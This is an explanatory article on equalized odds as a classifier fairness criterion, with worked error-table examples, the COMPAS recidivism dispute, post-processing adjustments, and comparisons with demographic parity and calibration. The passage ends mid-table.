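# Equalized odds as a fairness criterion for classifiers, and how it can diverge from morally justified treatment

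## Classifiers, recorded outcomes and error rates

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort people into categories such as "hire" and "reject". A classifier satisfies it when it makes errors at the same rates in every protected group, such as each race or sex. An error is a mismatch between the classifier's prediction about a person and the outcome that somebody recorded for that person. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), with lending, hiring, college admission and criminal justice in mind. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much equal error rates have to do with fair treatment. Much of the disagreement is about whether the recorded outcome ought to decide who gets the job, the loan or the release from jail.

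### Learning from past cases

An institution builds a classifier from records of past cases. Each record contains features, usually written X, and a label, usually written Y. The features are facts available at the time of the decision, such as a test score or years of experience. The label is the outcome somebody recorded later, such as whether a borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches the records for a rule that connects the features to the labels. For a new person whose outcome is still unknown, the rule uses the features to produce a prediction, written Ŷ and read "Y-hat".

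Many classifiers first compute a score, which estimates how likely a positive label is for someone with given features, and then compare the score with a threshold. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors when the score is as good as the features allow. An institution that considers a wrong "yes" much worse than a wrong "no" would set the threshold higher.

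A rule can fit old records closely by picking up chance patterns in them, so developers don't judge it on the records it learned from. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as relying on "one simple trick", splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Developers may use the training set however they like. They then run the finished classifier on the features of the test cases and count how often its predictions match the labels.

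Practitioners often call the test labels the "ground truth", but the test only compares predictions with entries in a dataset. If the entries are wrong, a classifier that reproduces them still gets a perfect score. Hardt and colleagues call Y the "true outcome", which is natural when Y records whether a borrower defaulted. Other labels are less reliable. Barocas and colleagues point out that a court can directly observe whether a defendant turned up for trial, but nobody can directly observe whether someone is a "good employee". An employer who wants to predict that has to pick something measurable. Performance reviews include any biases the managers had. Sales figures look more objective, but customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others because of prejudice. Barocas and colleagues consider a flaw in the label especially serious because, unlike a flaw in a feature, it is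 certain to pull the predictions away from what the employer meant to predict.

Testing for fairness also requires the protected attribute, written A, which records a person's race, sex or other group membership, because the groups cannot be compared without it. The classifier itself may or may not use A. Deleting A from the features achieves little when there are many of them, because features that each seem unrelated to A can usually predict it in combination. Barocas and colleagues give the example of web browsing. A visit to a single site may be only slightly more common among women, but a whole browsing history can reveal a person's gender quite accurately.

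### The trainee example

A made-up case will serve from here on. A company has run a training scheme for years and has taken on everyone who applied. At the end of the scheme a supervisor rated each trainee successful or not, and that rating is the label. The company now wants a classifier that will select future trainees from their application forms. It trains one on part of its records and tests it on 2,000 past trainees whom it held back, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. (The letter in "group A" is only a name, and has nothing to do with the A that stands for the protected attribute.)

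Supervisors rated 600 of the 1,000 trainees in group A successful, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, so the base rates here are 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier would have selected 480 of the 600 successful trainees in group A and 80 of the other 400. In group B, it would have selected 240 of the 300 successful trainees and 140 of the other 700. An error table, or confusion matrix, compares the predictions with the labels.

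| Group A | Rated successful | Not rated successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Not selected | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Rated successful | Not rated successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Not selected | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label who receive a positive prediction. It is 480/600 = 0.8 in group A and 240/300 = 0.8 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label who receive a positive prediction. It is 80/400 = 0.2 in group A and 140/700 = 0.2 in group B. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, or 0.2 in both groups. The classifier therefore has the same error rates in both groups even though the base rate in group A is twice that in group B. This is possible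 because each rate is a proportion of the people in a single column of the table, and that proportion can be the same however many people the column contains.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that match the label, is also 0.8 in both groups. Accuracy is a cruder measure than separate error rates for each column, because it doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. A classifier that rejected everyone in group B would be right about 700 of 1,000 people but would miss all 300 whom supervisors rated successful.

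The example is simpler than most real cases. The company took everyone on, so every trainee has a label, whereas a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the trainee scheme, each prediction also automatically becomes the matching decision. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, draw the error table for parole twice, once with predictions ("will reoffend") and once with decisions ("deny parole"). The two tables have the same entries only if decisions follow automatically from predictions, as they do in the trainee scheme.

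The tables don't show why supervisors rated half as many people successful in group B. Those trainees may actually have performed worse, or the supervisors may have marked them down. The counts and every rate computed from them would be the same either way.

### The COMPAS dispute

Error rates became a public issue in May 2016. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) charged that software used across the United States to predict future criminals was biased against black people. The software was Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores a defendant's risk of recidivism (committing another offence) from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold people in jail before trial.

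ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method and the full counts. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. Their label was a new arrest within two years, a stand-in for a new offence. COMPAS calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters counted medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism. The resulting error tables cover 7,214 defendants.

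Among black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 as higher risk (a medium or high score), a false positive rate of 44.8%. Among white defendants with no new arrest, it had rated 349 of 1,488 as higher risk, or 23.5%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had rated as low risk 47.7% of the white defendants who did have a new arrest, compared with 28.0% of the black defendants who did. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive predictions, the false positive rate was still higher for black defendants, at 16% compared with 5% for white defendants.

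Under COMPAS, a positive prediction counts against the defendant, so a false positive may mean that someone is jailed because of a mistaken forecast. In the trainee scheme, the people harmed by errors are instead the false negatives, whom the classifier rejects despite a good rating.

Northpointe answered that the scores were equally accurate for both races. ProPublica's own tables gave this claim a good deal of support. Of the black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% were arrested again, compared with 59% of the white defendants with that rating. ProPublica's reporters replied that the company was describing how well the test served its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants, especially those wrongly classed as future criminals. Both sides could be right about the same numbers because the two groups had different base rates.

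Those base rates turned out to contain a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the reporters' records ended around 1 April 2016, so that only people whom the county had scored by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped the later defendants who had no new arrest but had kept the 998 later defendants who did have one. Removing those 998 lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the figures by race is uneven:

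| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| Overall accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 62.4% | 68.9% |

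Correcting the mistake doesn't change the false positive rates, because they cover only people without a new arrest and the mistake affected only people with one. The false negative rates barely change, because the surplus defendants had much the same mix of scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's case is slightly weaker, because the correction slightly widens the gap between the two races in both overall accuracy and how often a higher-risk rating proved right.

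### Two senses of "fair"

None of this settles whether COMPAS treated anyone unfairly. Loi and Heitz observe that *Machine Bias* contains no clear argument for regarding unequal error rates as discriminatory. It needs one, though many readers evidently thought otherwise, because "fair" has two senses in this literature, and showing that a classifier is unfair in one sense doesn't by itself show that it is unfair in the other.

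In the statistical sense, a classifier is fair by a given criterion when certain proportions match across groups. The trainee classifier satisfies equalized odds. Anyone with the labels, the group memberships and the predictions can check this, and two people who check correctly will agree.

Calling a decision fair in the moral sense means claiming that it wrongs nobody in a particular way. Loi and Heitz describe one such wrong, discrimination, using an account they take from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. On this account, a decision-maker discriminates against someone by treating that person worse than another because the person belongs, or seems to belong, to a socially salient group such as a race or a religion. In addition, either acts of this kind must leave members of the group worse off relative to others, or the decision-maker must be acting from animosity or a belief that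 they are inferior. An error table doesn't record the reason for a decision or any harm it did to the person affected. Anyone who uses the table to argue that a decision was or was not discriminatory therefore has to supply premises about both from elsewhere.

Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, one could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed, or to scores that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. He holds that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of institutions, officials and rules in which an algorithm operates, so ascribing it to the algorithm alone is a category error. In Kentucky, one of his cases, introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than black ones. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion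 had been. The difference arose because judges in different regions responded differently to the scores, which an error table for the scores alone would not have shown. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient about bail.

Error rates may still matter morally. Barocas and colleagues, including Narayanan, hold that no statistical criterion is enough to establish that a system is fair. Yet Narayanan reports that their textbook also treats equality of error rates as a meaningful measure, with the caveat that such measures are at best diagnostics. On that view, a gap like the one in Broward County is a reason to investigate how the county treats its defendants.

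## What equalized odds requires and how it is tested and imposed

ProPublica compared two error rates across two racial groups. Hardt and colleagues gave a general condition that covers any number of groups and labels. A classifier satisfies equalized odds when its prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A are independent conditional on the label Y. Someone who knows a person's label therefore learns nothing more about the prediction by learning the person's group. One group may still receive a higher rate of positive predictions than another, but only because its labels are distributed differently. Barocas and colleagues call the same condition separation.

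When the labels and predictions are all yes or no, the condition comes down to two equations, which have to hold for every pair of groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper equation requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the lower one requires equal false positive rates. The trainee classifier satisfies both, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each group.

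Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper, keeps only the upper equation. In many settings a positive label marks the people who ought to get the benefit, such as borrowers who would repay. Equal opportunity gives those borrowers the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. The criterion that keeps only the lower equation is usually called predictive equality, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) lists it under that name. The gap in false positive rates, ProPublica's best-known finding, violates predictive equality.

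### Scores and ROC curves

The definition also applies to a score R, which satisfies equalized odds when R is independent of A given Y. If everyone in a group who scores above a chosen threshold gets a "yes", that threshold gives the group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. These can be plotted as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, from (0, 0), where nobody gets a "yes", to (1, 1), where everybody does. The path it traces is the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A score that is no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal line. The better the score separates positive from negative labels, the further the curve bulges towards the top left corner.

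A score satisfies equalized odds exactly when every group has the same ROC curve and reaches each point on it at the same threshold. Any single threshold then gives every group the same error rates. Identical curves alone are not enough. If every score in one group were ten points too high, the two curves would still coincide, but a shared threshold would produce different error rates. A developer could fix this by using a threshold ten points higher for that group.

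### Testing and measuring the gap

Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because testing it doesn't require the features or the classifier's code. With two groups and yes-or-no labels and predictions, a tester needs only the eight counts in two error tables, one for each group, which is why ProPublica could examine a proprietary product. But the same data may fit quite different reasons for the predictions, and Hardt and colleagues construct two such scenarios that no oblivious test can tell apart.

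A real classifier's error rates hardly ever match exactly across groups, so auditors report the size of the gap. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) defines the violation as the largest difference in either true positive rates or false positive rates between any two groups. For black and white defendants in ProPublica's original COMPAS figures, the true positive rates differ by 19.7 percentage points and the false positive rates by 21.4 (before rounding), so the violation is 0.214. Practitioners then choose a tolerance below which they treat a classifier as fair enough, since the definition of equalized odds doesn't say where to set it.

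Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, interpret the equal opportunity gap in terms of changes in the mix of groups. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in another. If the lender moves into areas with a different mix of groups among reliable borrowers, its overall approval rate for those borrowers could be anywhere between 60% and 90%. The equal opportunity gap of 0.3 is the furthest that rate can move when only the mix changes.

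Equalized odds is harder to test correctly when there are more than two labels. It still requires the groups to have the same distribution of predictions for each true label. A common shortcut is to test one label against all the rest, but Grazioso and colleagues show that this can hide disparities. Suppose supervisors rate trainees good, fair or poor, and the classifier correctly identifies 70% of the good trainees in both groups. If it predicts "fair" for the remaining good trainees in group A but "poor" for those in group B, a test of "good" against everything else won't detect this difference. Grazioso and colleagues therefore separate two measures. Diagonal equality compares how often each label is predicted correctly in each group, and off-diagonal equality compares how often each particular mistake occurs. If each mistake occurs at the same rate in every group, each correct prediction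 must too, so exact off-diagonal equality is equivalent to full equalized odds.

Auditors may also want to test groups defined by more than one attribute, such as black women, because a classifier can satisfy equalized odds for race and for sex separately and still violate it for the two combined. But combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained a model on the COMPAS data and found an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. In a group of one, any error rate that can be computed is either 0 or 1. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed eight people, the gap fell to 0.296.

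Dropping small groups means that nobody checks how the classifier treats them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain. Suppose a subgroup's true positive rate is 15 points below everyone else's. If the confidence interval for that difference runs from 4 to 26 points, the measure records 4. If the subgroup is smaller and the interval runs from −3 to 33, the measure records zero. A zero therefore means only that the data don't establish a gap, and the subgroup may still be treated unequally.

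Software now does most of this measurement. According to Narla, the widely used open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 evaluate a model at a single point in time, while Amazon's commercial SageMaker Clarify recomputes bias metrics on live data at scheduled intervals. Grazioso and colleagues have released an open-source library for auditing several classes and groups at once. Auditors choose the metric, even where the law requires an examination for bias. The European Union's AI Act imposes that duty on providers of high-risk systems but doesn't specify how to measure bias. The obligations for one large category of these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

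### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to turn a classifier that fails the test into one that passes, without retraining it. The adjusted decision may depend only on the original prediction or score, the person's group and, if necessary, a random draw. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this kind of adjustment as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates.

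Suppose the trainee company has a weaker classifier than before. In group A it still has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. In group B the false positive rate is also 0.2, but the true positive rate is only 0.6, so the classifier misses more of the good candidates there. The company can adjust four probabilities, two for each group: the probability of selecting someone the classifier recommends and the probability of selecting someone it rejects. Setting these to 1 and 0 in both groups would leave the classifier as it is.

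Each choice of probabilities for a group produces a pair of error rates, which can be plotted as a point on the same kind of graph as before. The points the company can reach form a four-sided region. Its corners are (0, 0), where the company selects nobody; (1, 1), where it selects everybody; the original classifier's point; and the point for a classifier that reverses every prediction. The company can reach any other point in the region by choosing randomly among these four policies, but it cannot reach points outside the region because the adjustment adds no new information about the applicants.

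Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where their regions overlap. The company picks the point in the overlap with the lowest expected cost of errors. Because the cost and the constraints are both linear in the four probabilities, this is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

In the example, group B's region lies entirely inside group A's. If both kinds of error are equally costly and the base rates are the same as before, the best shared point is group B's current one. The company therefore keeps following the classifier for group B. In group A, it now selects a recommended person with probability 11/15 and a rejected person with probability 1/15. This gives group A a true positive rate of 0.8 × 11/15 + 0.2 × 1/15 = 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2 × 11/15 + 0.8 × 1/15 = 0.2, which match group B's rates.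 Of the 600 successful trainees in group A, the company would now select 360 instead of 480.

A score allows a finer adjustment than a yes-or-no prediction. Each group's reachable region is the area between the diagonal and its ROC curve, with any dents in the curve filled in by mixing thresholds. Fixed thresholds, even different ones for each group, can satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' curves meet, which may be only at the corners, where everybody or nobody gets a "yes". To reach other points, the decision-maker uses two thresholds for a group. People above the higher threshold always get a "yes", people below the lower one never do, and those in between get a "yes" with some fixed probability. Equal opportunity only requires the groups' points to be at the same height on the graph, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

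A classifier can be trained without regard to fairness and adjusted afterwards to satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues prove that the result is nearly as good as the best classifier satisfying equalized odds if the underlying score is close to the best possible score. Let d be the largest difference, over all thresholds and all combinations of group and label, between the share of people who clear the threshold under the score in use and the share who clear it under the best possible score. The adjusted classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier satisfying equalized odds by at most 2√2 × d. If no error carries a loss above 1 and d is 0.01, the excess is at most about 0.028.

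Researchers nevertheless published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on the method. Cruz and Hardt tested a range of alternatives by training 11,000 models, mostly on American census data. Some methods altered the training data, and others added a fairness constraint to training. At every level of violation they examined, adjusting the most accurate model matched or beat the other methods. They suggest that earlier comparisons went wrong because they started from base models of different quality, or compared a method that equalized error rates exactly with methods that only came close. They tested only tabular data, and they acknowledge that other researchers have constructed theoretical cases in which the adjustment is not optimal. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on artificial records generated to protect people's privacy, the equalized odds adjustment was again among the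 most reliable methods.

The method can still widen the equalized odds gap. Narla applied Fairlearn's version to data on criminal justice, income, bar exams, lending, health care and schooling. By that study's figures, the gap narrowed in 15 of 21 combinations of dataset and model and widened in the other six. Three of the six were lending models whose gaps were already below 0.08. The other three were random forests, a type of model that can fit its training records almost perfectly. Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same records, and such thresholds work poorly on new people.

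### What the criterion costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested the criterion on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They counted a person as defaulting if, within the following 18 to 24 months, the person fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account. The protected attribute was race, recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. They imagined a lender who profits from any group of borrowers in which more than 82% do not default, so a bad loan costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower. They then calculated the most profitable lending policy under each of five rules.

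| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualify in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in each race | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of all people qualify in each race | 69.8% |

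Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity removes that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds costs 19.8% because it also requires the lender to refuse defaulters at the same rate in every racial group. Under equal opportunity alone, the lender can refuse a larger share of white defaulters than of other defaulters, because the scores predicted default most accurately for white people.

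Equalized odds requires all groups to share one point on the graph, and that point can't be above any group's curve. The best available trade-offs therefore follow whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. A lender cannot raise the lowest curve by moving thresholds, so it has to give up accuracy in the groups for which the score works better. In the credit data, equalized odds also made lending more cautious overall, and non-defaulters of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan.

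The exact percentages depend on the setup. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly than default on a new loan, which is far rarer. A score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, corresponded to an 18% chance of default on some account but about a 2% chance on an individual new loan.

### The case for the criterion

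Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly because a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies it, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. Imposing the criterion can reduce accuracy only when predictions are imperfect, and the loss shrinks as they improve.

The more distinctive argument in "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" is that equalized odds moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker. A lender that simply maximizes profit may have little reason to learn how to assess a small minority group. It can refuse most of the group's members, including reliable borrowers it fails to identify. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for that group limit what the lender can do with all its customers, however small the group is. The lender then loses money and has a reason to collect better data. The paper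 recommends adjusting the classifier only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

The argument is persuasive where the decision-maker both bears the loss and can improve the predictions. It is weaker where the party that bears the loss can't improve them, as when a public body buys its classifier. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges like this one use software from outside vendors to predict which students will fail to finish, and advisers contact the students it flags. The researchers built a replica of such a system and adjusted only its output, using six methods, one of them designed specifically for equalized odds. Measured by equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity, the adjustments moved errors from group to group without consistently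 reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations had used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A college in this position can't build a better model itself, and its vendor may be under no pressure to do so.

The loss falls on others as well as the decision-maker. In the adjusted trainee scheme, the company loses 120 good trainees, and those 120 people lose their places.

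### Objections to group-specific thresholds

To equalize error rates, a lender may have to approve a member of one group with a score that would get a member of another group refused. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) reports the common objection that this holds people to different standards because of a characteristic that should be irrelevant. The paper also explains that different thresholds imply different relative costs for the two kinds of error. If a score is an accurate probability and correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold that minimizes expected cost is the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. For the lender in the credit study, this is 82/(82 + 18), or 0.82. If the lender used 0.75 for one race, it would be treating a bad loan to a member of that race as only three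 times as costly as a missed good one, instead of 4.6 times.

Weerts and colleagues think that such a difference can sometimes be justified. A loan refusal may do more harm to people who have less money or who have trouble borrowing elsewhere, and a history of injustice may give a group a stronger claim not to be refused by mistake. A single threshold can also hold groups to different standards. If biased managers have taken roughly the same amount off every woman's appraisal score, a woman needs to be better than a man to get the same score, and a lower threshold for women restores equal treatment.

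These replies support thresholds chosen to match a known harm or bias. The equalized odds adjustment sets thresholds to equalize error rates while minimizing loss, and Weerts and colleagues note that it does not incorporate any further view about who should bear which burdens. Its thresholds could match the justified ones, but nothing in the method makes that likely.

### Objections to deciding by lot

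Randomization has drawn more criticism than separate thresholds. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) lists three complaints, all of which apply to the adjusted trainee scheme. The company ignores information it already has when it turns down people its classifier recommends. It treats members of group A unequally, since two of them with the same prediction can get different answers by chance. And neither group has a reason to want the change, because group A does worse and group B does no better, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality.

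Weerts and colleagues add that people expect a serious decision to rest on reasons, and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a random one. Narla found that Fairlearn's adjustment gave different outputs on identical runs because its random seed had to be set separately from those of the underlying models. An institution that overlooked this setting might be unable to reproduce a decision that an applicant appealed.

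One defence is that the method randomizes only in doubtful cases. When the method uses a score, people well above or below the thresholds get a definite answer, and chance decides only for those in between. Weerts and colleagues find this defence incomplete because scores near the thresholds don't always reflect real uncertainty about a person, and because there is no limit on how wide the band between the two thresholds may be, so in an extreme case it could cover a whole group.

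Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness often requires a lottery. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it directly to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives each claim some weight. If one claim is slightly stronger, that patient should have a better chance but not a certainty. Jain and colleagues add that predictions of merit or need are uncertain, and that when many employers buy the same screening software, a fixed rule can reject the same people at all of them.

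This is a good argument for lotteries that give people with equal claims equal chances, as Broome's does, but the lottery in the adjusted trainee scheme doesn't do that. A recommended applicant from group B is certain of a place, while a recommended applicant from group A has 11 chances in 15, because group A's error rate has to match group B's. The argument also depends on scarcity. Scarcity does soften the levelling-down objection, as Weerts and colleagues point out, because an interview denied to one applicant is available to another. Medical diagnosis is different, because making a test less accurate for one group of patients doesn't help the others.

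Other defences of randomization are more limited. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) argues that among imperfect procedures, only random ones can be fair to every group. If a court acquits whenever certain facts hold, innocent defendants for whom they hold form a group with a better chance of acquittal than other innocent defendants. But equalized odds is not meant to protect groups defined by the court's own criteria, and the paper's example of a procedure that avoids the problem is acquittal by coin toss. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) makes a more practical point, that an institution can meet transparency requirements by publishing its lottery in full, including the odds. This addresses worries about secrecy, but not the complaint of an applicant who lost the draw. Randomizing can also be more accurate than the fixed rules that meet the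 same constraint. In an example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only fixed rules that satisfied demographic parity were to accept everyone or no one, and both were wrong half the time, while a randomized rule that satisfied it was wrong three times in eight.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues would avoid the lottery by gathering more information about the people who are hardest to classify. They tested this on four datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households where the task was to identify the poor. By varying how many facts they collected about each group, they equalized both error rates across groups without randomizing. With the same total amount of information, their approach made substantially fewer errors than the randomized classifiers they compared it with. Hardt and colleagues hoped their criterion would encourage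 this kind of investment, but it is possible only for institutions that can still ask for more information before they decide.

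## Comparison with demographic parity and calibration

The trainee classifier has the same error rates in both groups, but it selects 56% of group A and only 38% of group B, which violates demographic parity. It also violates predictive parity, a form of calibration, because supervisors had rated 85.7% of the people it selects from group A as successful, but only 63.2% of those from group B. When base rates differ, as they do here, any classifier with equal error rates violates demographic parity unless it is no better than guessing, and violates predictive parity unless it never selects the wrong person.

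### What each criterion compares

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires the same share of positive decisions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The definition of demographic parity doesn't include the label Y, so an auditor can test for it without knowing anyone's actual outcome. Some writers prefer it for that reason when they distrust the labels.

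Equalized odds holds the label fixed and compares predictions. Calibration reverses this, holding the score R fixed and comparing labels. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Sufficiency is the general condition that the label is independent of the group given the score or prediction. Predictive parity is the version for yes-or-no predictions, in which a prediction is equally likely to be right in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) applies it only to positive predictions, requiring every group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a positive prediction is right. Full sufficiency also requires negative predictions to be right equally often across groups.

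Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, sort the criteria by the people whom each one compares. Their scheme fits the trainee example as follows:

| Criterion | People compared | What has to match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Share selected | 56% | 38% |
| Equalized odds | Those rated successful | Share selected | 80% | 80% |
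| Equalized odds | Those not rated successful | Share selected | 20% | 20% |
| Sufficiency | Those selected | Share rated successful | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| Sufficiency | Those not selected | Share rated successful | 27.3% | 9.7% |

The main argument for calibration is that it lets a decision-maker interpret a score the same way for every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if a score of 7 went with a higher risk in one group than in another, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat two people with a 7 differently because of their groups. Calibration is also the older standard. According to Chouldechova, specialists in educational and psychological testing widely accept it and describe a test that meets it as free of predictive bias. It also often takes no extra effort to achieve, since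 Hertweck and Heitz report experimental evidence that models trained without any fairness constraint tend to come close to sufficiency.

Computer scientists have criticized demographic parity more harshly. Hardt and colleagues call it seriously flawed, repeating two objections from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. One is that it permits careless selection in one of the groups. The company could pick 450 of the 600 successful trainees in group A and 450 people at random from group B. It would have selected 45% of each group, but only about 135 of its choices from group B would have been successful. This can happen unintentionally when the company has too little data about group B to do better than guess.

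The other objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction. A classifier that matched every rating would select 60% of group A and 30% of group B. To bring group B up to 60%, the company would have to add 300 people whom supervisors had not rated successful. The objection is strong when the label is something like loan default, but much weaker when the label is a supervisor's opinion.

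Some versions of demographic parity allow a gap between groups' selection rates. Hardt and colleagues describe one that other researchers based on the "80% rule" in American legal writing, which compares the rates as a ratio. Group B's selection rate is 38/56, or 68%, of group A's, so the trainee classifier would fail that test too.

### The conflict with demographic parity

Everyone whom a classifier selects is either a true positive or a false positive. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

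selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In group A this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and in group B it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

For the trainees, the gap is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, meaning that a successful trainee is no more likely to be selected than an unsuccessful one.

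McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, uses the same formula to show that equalized odds makes the gap in selection rates smaller than the gap in base rates unless the classifier is perfect, because TPR − FPR is otherwise less than 1. For the trainee classifier, a 30-point gap in base rates becomes an 18-point gap in selection rates. An employer who adopts equalized odds therefore partly levels outcomes between groups, even if they reject any such levelling, and the worse the predictions are, the more levelling occurs.

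McNamara also proves a version for error rates that match only approximately. For the trainees, it implies that small departures from equalized odds would not achieve demographic parity. If the overall error rates stayed the same, at least one group's true or false positive rate would have to differ from the overall rate by about 19% of its value.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds on the graph used for ROC curves. The points that give a group a selection rate of q lie on a straight line, which slopes down more steeply the lower the group's base rate is. Every group's line passes through (q, q), because a lottery that selects each person with probability q has that selection rate in any group. If two groups have different base rates, their lines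 cross only at (q, q), so a classifier can satisfy both criteria only on the diagonal, where predictions are no better than guesses.

Their numerical example is an invented bank that decides which mortgage applications deserve a full review. In its records, a third of experienced workers repaid on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. The table gives four policies, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell:

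| Policy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
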